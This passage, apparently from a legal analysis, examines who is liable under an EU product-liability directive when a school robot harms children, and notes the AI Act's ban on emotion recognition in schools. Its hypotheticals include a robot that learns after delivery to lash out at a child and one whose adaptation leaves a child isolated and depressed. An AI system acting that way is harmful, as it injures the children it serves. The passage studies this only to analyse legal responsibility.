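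In the second version, the maker would struggle to defend itself by calling the child's behaviour unforeseeable, because it sold the robot for use with autistic children and should have expected behaviour that other children seldom show. Under the directive's preamble, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm, even if the robot learned to lash out after delivery. The maker could still escape liability if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has ruled out that defence.

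A claim against the company that runs the robots needs different evidence. The parents might show that the company ignored the instructions, skipped a safety update or crowded the robot into a corner with ten children. Fernández Llorca and colleagues think that a claim against the school would probably fail, because the robot was meant to work without a teacher's supervision. That seems right for a first accident, but a court might well decide differently if a teacher had seen the robot swing at another child and left it running the next day.

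If the log shows that someone logged in as a technician and commanded the arm to swing while the child stood in front of it, the parents could claim for intentional wrongdoing. They would have to prove who it was and that the person meant to hit the child. In England, this could be battery, which doesn't require an injury. It can still be the worst claim to rely on, because intention is hard to prove, the person may have little money, and liability insurance often excludes deliberate acts. The parents could also sue the maker if poor security had let the person in, since under the directive another person's wrongdoing doesn't reduce what the maker owes them.

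In a third version of the case, the harm is psychological. A child without autism plays with the robot in every break, and the robot adapts so well that the child loses interest in other children and becomes depressed. The directive covers depression because it is medically recognised, but the cause is much harder to establish. The robot may have made the child lonely, or the child may have sought it out because they were already lonely. The log would record how many hours they spent together, but not whether the loneliness came first. The maker could also point out that the robot had kept the child comfortable, as its designers intended.

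A robot like this might not be legal in a European school today because it recognises emotions. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Helping autistic children might qualify as a medical reason, but entertaining their classmates during the break almost certainly wouldn't.
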